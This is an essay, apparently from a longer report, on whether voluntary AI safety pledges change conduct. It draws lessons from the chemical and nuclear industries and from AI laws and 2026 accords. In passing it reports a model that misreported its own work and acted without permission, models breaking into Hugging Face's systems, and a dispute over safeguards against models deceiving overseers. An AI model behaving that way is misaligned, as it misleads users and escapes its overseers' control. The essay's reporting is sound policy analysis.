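OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

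Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something it could have sold.

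OpenAI gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than the headlines suggested. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and a company that can't serve its existing demand loses less by delaying a new product. Earlier in September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

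OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who ask a model to update their accounts need to know whether it did so, and they won't want it to open other files without asking. In Seoul, OpenAI promised to withhold a model for certain severe risks, but the problems Jain described are not obviously among them. Perhaps the company would have made the same decision if it had never signed a pledge.

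Staff seem to have had the most direct influence, since researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Managers were probably more willing to listen after a summer of incidents with misbehaving AI systems, warnings from former researchers, and several resignations. The law may also have contributed, because OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general allows a safety committee to halt a release. This gives managers a reason to take such warnings seriously before the committee does.

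OpenAI had already slowed down once that year, pausing parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August because of the model's potential hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model, and released it in early September.

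### Pausing together

A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. As a response to this problem, Askell and colleagues mention OpenAI's promise, in its charter, to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. In September 2026, Sam Altman raised with OpenAI's staff the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers. Siddiqui thought competitors might be hard to persuade.

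*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a more detailed proposal that OpenAI made on 30 November. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds, and at each one they would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before building anything more capable. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

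OpenAI's argument is sound, even though OpenAI has an interest in rules that would also slow its rivals. In the two-company example, a company that knows its rival must stop at the same point no longer has to fear getting 1 while the rival gets 4. Each company would still need a way to check whether the other had stopped. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It wants developers to use this alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. It has not said exactly where the first threshold should be or what a company would have to do to pass the check.

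## Has voluntary self-regulation changed conduct in other industries?

AI pledges are only a few years old, and most leading developers have signed at least one, so researchers have few non-signers to compare with signers. Older industries offer better evidence. In the US chemical industry, some companies joined a self-regulation programme and many didn't, and the law required both groups to report their pollution.

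### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

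*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to adopt certain procedures but could decide how much pollution to cut. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year. The industry association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks are similar in that each company sets its own risk thresholds.

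King and Lenox expected such a programme to suffer from adverse selection, in which poor performers join for protection. Suppose a clean company and a dirty one can both join for the same fee, and outsiders can't easily tell which is which. The dirty company gains more from membership because it has more to fear from protesters and lawsuits. After an accident, for example, it can tell a court that it followed the industry's accepted practice. As more dirty companies join, membership becomes a weaker sign to the public that a company is clean.

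They also expected moral hazard, where companies make less effort after joining because membership protects them from criticism. But members might also shame one another into improving, or share useful methods. Only data could show which effect was stronger.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

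The researchers weighted each facility's reported emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of that size, making that kind of product, would normally emit in that year, and classed any facility that emitted more as dirty for its type.

The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others of their type, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. They were also larger and better known. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was small, about 6 percent of a standard deviation in the companies' scores, but statistically significant.

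King and Lenox also used a stricter method that compares each company with itself before and after joining or leaving. The estimate was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. That method relies on the few companies that changed status, so it could easily miss a real effect. The results are therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement.

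The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. King and Lenox found that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. They suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Other changes, such as the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, might also explain the faster improvement. Whatever the cause, judging Responsible Care only by its members' falling emissions would give it far too much credit.

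Members might have polluted more for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

Their method relies on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of the chemical company Dow facing local political pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow has to do that work anyway, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper. But the pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change a plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants with sister plants under pressure pollute differently from similar plants without such sister plants, membership is the likely reason. The researchers also used whether a company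 had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since such a company had probably joined for other benefits, such as lobbying.

"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" (2013) found that membership in Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with statistically similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel about four years of reductions.

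The method assumes that what happens at one plant doesn't affect the company's other plants. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana to escape the pressure, the method would wrongly count the extra pollution there as an effect of Responsible Care. The size of the increase also depends on the data and the model. In the draft, which used a smaller sample, the main analysis found no significant change in pollution per employee. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

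Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3 percent reduction. When members were matched with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

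The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense if members mostly used the programme to learn from one another. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, so managers want to know how others prevent explosions. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours instead. If this explanation is right, Responsible Care had an effect on accidents without constraining companies much, because it helped them do something already in their interest.

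### What outside certification added

The Duke Chronicle reported Michael Lenox's critical findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied in the article that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added outside checks on security. From 2005, every member had to get third-party certification.

King and Lenox had hoped that such checks would help separate clean companies from dirty ones. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested this with data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after the new rule with the change at other plants, and found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of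 accidents*, made a similar comparison of the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities, and also found no significant effect.

These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they count against the idea that an outside check is enough. Perhaps the auditors had too little to check. If a programme requires a company to have a system for managing waste, an auditor can confirm that the system exists while the company pollutes as much as before. An auditor of an AI company would have the same problem with a promise to "assess risks" that sets no limit on acceptable risk.

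### Programmes that governments ran or encouraged

Governments have also asked companies for voluntary environmental promises, as the White House later did with AI. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited a book of seven case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, and summarised it in Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*. The programmes' estimated effects ranged from zero to 28 percent, but those of the energy and climate programmes were all below 10 percent, and typically closer to 5.

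A pledge by German industry shows why results should be compared with earlier trends. In 1995 industrial associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 percent from its 1987 level by 2005, and by 2000 they had met most of these commitments. Only the cement industry had enough historical data to test whether the pledge made a difference. Its fuel efficiency had improved at about the same annual rate as over the previous two decades, so cement makers would probably have made the same progress without the pledge.

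The 28 percent is the best result in the review and one of the most disputed. It came from the 33/50 programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by half between 1988 and 1995. Companies cut them by much more, and several studies attributed part of the reduction to the programme. However, an international treaty was phasing out two of the chemicals at the time, and a later study that excluded those two found that taking part led to higher emissions.

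Stronger incentives helped less than one might expect. Denmark refunded nearly all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive companies that agreed to an energy audit and made the improvements that would pay for themselves quickly enough. A company that broke the agreement had to repay the whole refund. The estimated savings were still only 2 to 8 percent. Across the programmes, rewards and threats affected how many companies joined more than how much each one changed.

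Morgenstern and Pizer still see a use for voluntary programmes when a law would take years or lacks support, and a 5 percent cut in a country's energy use is worth having. But they find it hard to recommend them to anyone who wants "major changes in behavior". Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies and also found that voluntary programmes fell short, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall suggested that some companies outside the programmes set more demanding goals than members did.

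### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

A company's principles might also work by influencing the engineers who read them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

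Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone considered 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had asked online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could download company code to a personal hard drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office.

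Reading the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see the code.

The experiment probably understates how much a code could affect behavior. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, and a sample this small could miss a modest effect. Participants only read the code once, whereas a company can train its staff and discipline those who break the rules. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, with several finding that codes reduced unethical choices. But the Partnership on AI's tenets are much vaguer than the ACM code, so there is little reason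 to expect them to have more effect if a company only puts them on its website.

Knowing about a real scandal may matter more. Nineteen students said they recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of them would have written the software. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so these students may already have been more interested in ethics.

### How nuclear operators police one another

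The US nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to inspect one another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry.

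INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and writing up the results. About a third of them worked for other nuclear companies and joined only for that inspection, so they knew from experience where to look for problems.

Each site got a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and revealed every grade. Anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The public never saw the grades, but two other organisations could make a bad one expensive:

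- The industry's mutual insurer, which the nuclear companies own together, looked at the grades and charged safer sites less. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its cover.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, heard from INPO about serious problems and could shut a plant.

The case that established INPO's authority depended on action by the regulator, the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and held more inspections, but was not satisfied with the plant's response. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. The owner then needed approval for a recovery plan. A panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

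The nuclear industry has far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and it has cut what the commission calls its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of its level then. The share of time that reactors were running rose from about 60 percent to more than 90 percent, according to Claims Journal (2010). Reactors earn money only when they run, which helps to explain why companies accepted the inspections.

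It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The regulator was also pressing for safer plants, and because all the operators joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members. In that respect, the evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, have said that some inspections lacked rigour and have questioned whether a body can be impartial when the industry pays for it. But INPO helped force out the leaders of a powerful member, which Responsible Care never did.

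People who know INPO disagree about why it works. Executives involved with it told Claims Journal that the attention of chief executives and private criticism from peers mattered more than federal power. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also lists its independence and its exclusive focus on safety. King and Lenox put more weight on the NRC, the regulator that the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom case supports their view, because INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect until the NRC closed it.

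The operators also had a strong reason to care about one another's mistakes. A second meltdown anywhere in the country could have closed every plant. In the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the US government says the industry supports INPO because it recognizes that any one company's actions affect them all. INPO still has an official role and helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

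### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Several recent papers compare AI with nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to AI among the industries it covers, because an accident in either field could cause more harm than the industry could pay for. But industries that pose similar risks may differ in how well they can regulate themselves.

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Leading AI developers |
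|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes, 26 in 2011 | Yes, though some are in other countries |
| Little competition for customers | Yes | No |
| Inspection by peers | Every two years | No regular system |
| An insurer that rewards safety | Yes, one the operators own | No equivalent |
| A regulator that can close a member | Yes | Not in the United States |
| Shared ruin after an accident | Very likely | Uncertain |

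Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. Regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs had little fear of losing customers to a rival. An AI developer that delays a model might well lose them. Peer inspection would also be more awkward, because a Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn things that Google could use. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected the same difficulty in oil drilling, where companies guard their technology more closely than nuclear operators do.

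The commission also advised against letting the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, do the inspecting, because it had long lobbied against stricter safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum would face a similar objection if it became the AI industry's inspector, since it represents the companies to governments. The Partnership on AI is more independent but far too small for the job. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, more than ten times the Partnership's recent staff and revenue.

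Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers whether AI developers could copy the nuclear insurer. Trout argues that a disaster at one company, an "AI Three Mile Island", would damage the reputation of all of them, which should give them a common interest in safety. But they are also competing for market share, and Trout doubts that they would form a mutual insurer for catastrophes unless a law required insurance. Trout's employer insures AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, though the argument about competition doesn't depend on that.

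So far, an accident at one AI developer has not halted the others. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI itself released a more capable model by early September. Nobody died in that incident, and a much worse one might change the AI industry's attitude as quickly as Three Mile Island changed the nuclear power industry's.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, finds researchers quite optimistic that AI safety rules can build on those for nuclear power. Their optimism is mostly about government regulation modeled on agencies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so it doesn't extend to pledges. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four ways to govern AI models in use, mainly because some safeguards work only if a trusted outsider can certify them. This rating covers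 self-regulation without an independent certifier, and the paper allows that an industry consortium with accredited laboratories might do better.

Adverse selection seems weaker in AI than in the chemical industry, which is encouraging. Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, whereas the first AI companies to sign the White House commitments later scored highest on keeping them. A study that didn't correct for who joined would therefore make Responsible Care look less effective than it was, but would probably make an AI pledge look more effective than it was.

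## What can make a voluntary pledge enforceable?

Nuclear operators took INPO's inspections seriously partly because the federal regulator could close their plants. Few AI pledges have a regulator behind them, but a company that breaks one can still face penalties under laws that prohibit misleading customers or require companies to follow their published policies. California's attorney general can also enforce an agreement with OpenAI under charity law, but most AI companies are not controlled by a charity.

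### Laws against misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Suppose the chatbot company advertises that it red-teams every model for three weeks, and a hospital chooses it for that reason. If its engineers spent only one afternoon red-teaming the latest model, the FTC would have a good case. The FTC would have a weak case against a company that fell short of the Partnership on AI's tenets, because members promise only to "endeavor to uphold" them and few customers have read them.

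The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can get an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. The FTC has also acted on claims about AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

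These cases were about privacy and product quality. The FTC does not appear to have brought one over a pledge on extreme risks, where it would be harder to show that the promise mattered to customers. President Trump has not encouraged the agency to bring such a case. In September 2026, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI but left out the FTC, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

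Laws against deception also do little to stop a company from changing its mind, because it can withdraw a pledge before acting against it. After Google removed its promise about weapons from its website, for example, customers could hardly say that the promise was still misleading them.

Investors in a public share offering have similar protection because they can sue over false statements in the prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to a Reuters report that Duball cites. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to describe its safety work accurately to investors, but it may find this easiest if it promises them very little.

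### Laws that make companies follow their own policies

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
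- publish any important change to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release;
- say in that report how far outside evaluators took part in testing.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The third of those duties addresses the lack of a deadline in the earlier pledges. Google took 22 days to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and could say that it had never promised a date. Under SB 53, it would have been late from the first day. Google might still have called the release experimental, since the law exempts models that a developer shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but that exemption would be difficult to apply to a model with hundreds of millions of potential users.

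SB 53 leaves the company to decide how demanding its framework is. The chatbot company has to red-team for three weeks if it writes that it will, but if it writes only that it will test "appropriately", it has almost nothing to break. This gives company lawyers more reason to prefer goals to promises, so the law may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with nonbinding goals less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons and there is no evidence that the law was one of them.

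Enforcement can depend heavily on a framework's wording, as a complaint against OpenAI shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, such as by deceiving its overseers, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

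OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the framework. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

The ambiguity of its promise gave OpenAI a defence, and might have done the same when it promised 20 percent of computing power to its Superalignment team. This time, the attorney general could ask a court which reading is right. The Midas Project can't, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any against OpenAI.

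OpenAI also faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. According to Duball, an advocacy group and a law firm filed the suit in San Francisco under a California computer fraud law. They also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't escape blame by saying its models acted on their own. The suit is private, not an enforcement action under SB 53. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the break-in on that ground.

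The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A company could easily gain more than $1 million by launching early. Bad publicity after a court ruling might cost it more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but untested, because it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the act will create an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

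The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has much larger penalties behind it. Companies choose whether to sign the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, but they must obey the AI Act either way. The code sets out one way to comply with the Act, and companies that don't sign must show their compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

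Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A company that leaves the code of practice still has these duties because they come from the EU AI Act, whereas Baidu was no longer bound by the Partnership on AI's tenets once it left. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer yet, so it is unclear how strictly it will interpret the Act or the code.

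### Outside auditors

Penalties deter companies only if somebody can detect a breach. An outside evaluator usually tests a model, while an auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would. An evaluator might spend two weeks trying to make the chatbot company's new model insult people. An auditor would check the engineers' logs to see whether they had spent the promised three weeks trying to do the same.

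So far, the outsiders AI developers use have mostly been evaluators, such as METR and Apollo, which tested OpenAI's o1. SB 53 requires the larger companies to disclose how they use outsiders but doesn't require them to hire any. The European code requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and can't find anyone suitable.

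An audit would need at least three things that model tests don't always have: a standard to check against, access to internal records, and a way for the public to learn the result. The Global Network Initiative's assessors had the first two, though their standard was easy to meet. The chemical industry's outside certifiers may have lacked even a clear standard.

### Employees who report a breach

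Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor could find it. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. But employees who speak up may lose their jobs. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

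SB 53 now forbids companies to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. It protects people whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has the authority to deal with the problem. Larger developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

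In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

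Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. OpenAI has good reasons to control sensitive information, which might help a rival or a thief. But evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. If employees can be fired for a careless email to METR, they will probably answer its questions more cautiously, whatever the reason for these dismissals.

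SB 53 might not have helped the three even if they were reporting a danger, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance with an evaluator on a list of what staff may discuss, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Such rules became more urgent that autumn, when six companies promised to hire outside auditors.

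### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI.

The two-page accord describes four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

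1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use. They cover risks such as hacking and biological weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

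The accord had no deadlines at first, but in December the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

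Parts of this pledge are specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken them. A journalist can ask Meta on 1 January who its auditor is, and if it has none, it will have missed a clear deadline. No comparable question would show that a company had broken the Partnership on AI's 2016 tenets. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies must hire them a month before the standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could be confirming that a company follows very weak rules.

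Outsiders will find it much harder to learn what an auditor found than whether a company hired one, because the reports go to the company's own board. If the board doesn't release them, the public will have to trust the directors to act on them, much as it trusts OpenAI's safety committee now.

Whether the accord changes conduct probably depends on the company. OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to delay releases, and Anthropic had already promised outside reviews of its risk reports in some circumstances. The accord may require more of xAI, which was slow to report on the safety of Grok 4. To measure any change, researchers could record which of the four layers each company had on 28 September 2026 and check again in February 2027. They had no such baseline for the 2023 White House commitments.

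The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no announced penalty for breaking it. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the December dates as binding deadlines but adds that the consequences of missing one are unknown. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate. Still, a company that ignored a public promise to the president might reasonably worry about its government contracts, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

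In August, the government and developers agreed on an earlier voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government kept the rules private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A company could repeatedly break such rules without journalists noticing.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

On 9 November 2026, nine companies and nine governments signed the Paris Call at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts only six countries but adds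 a tenth company, Sakana AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

The developers' firmest promise is to build ways of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This is specific enough that a company without such a mechanism would be breaking its word. The promise does not cover copies that other people have downloaded, which matters for signatories such as Mistral that publish model weights. Outsiders would also need the company's help to check that the mechanism exists and works.

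The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Read literally, this wording has no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense, because a company that already allows no outside testing could continue as before.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment could become demanding if governments set strict standards, but it adds little where the law already requires compliance and nothing where there are no standards.

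Developers only "recognize the importance" of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. OpenAI signed this exactly a month after it announced the three dismissals. The governments made a firmer promise to offer confidential channels through which employees can report risks without fear of retaliation. A government channel could help more than a company's own, particularly for an employee who thinks senior managers are the problem.

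Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. The call contains no shared limits on risk, so two companies could find the same danger in their models and make opposite decisions about release without either violating it.

The Dumfries House Principles appeared on 4 December. King Charles had invited AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organises policy conferences, then ran confidential discussions on the text. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) calls the principles a framework for a "human-centred approach". According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore the only companies that signed all three of that autumn's pledges.

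The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control, along with fairness, prudence and human dignity. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The foundation told reporters that the principles were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

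These principles are about as vague as the tenets of a decade earlier. Neither "honest by design" nor the Partnership's promise to ensure that AI is trustworthy specifies what would count as failure, so a company could cite almost any safety work as evidence of compliance.

| Pledge | Its firmest promise | Could outsiders catch a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenets, 2016 | Oppose uses of AI that violate human rights | Only in an extreme case |
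| White House accord, September 2026 | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December | Yes, by asking who the auditor is |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Be able to shut down models under the company's control | Only with access to the company |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Keep people in control of AI | Hardly ever |

The vaguest of the three AI pledges from autumn 2026 is also the newest, so pledges have not simply become more precise over time. The accord is the easiest to check, mainly because the task force added dates more than two months after the companies signed.

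### Do pledges help or delay regulation?

Supporters of voluntary pledges point first to speed. The White House accord came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, while Congress was deadlocked. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". Companies can also revise a pledge faster than Congress can amend a law, which is useful when models change every few months.

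Trump made a related argument about expertise, saying that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex, and praised the companies' "self-policing". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

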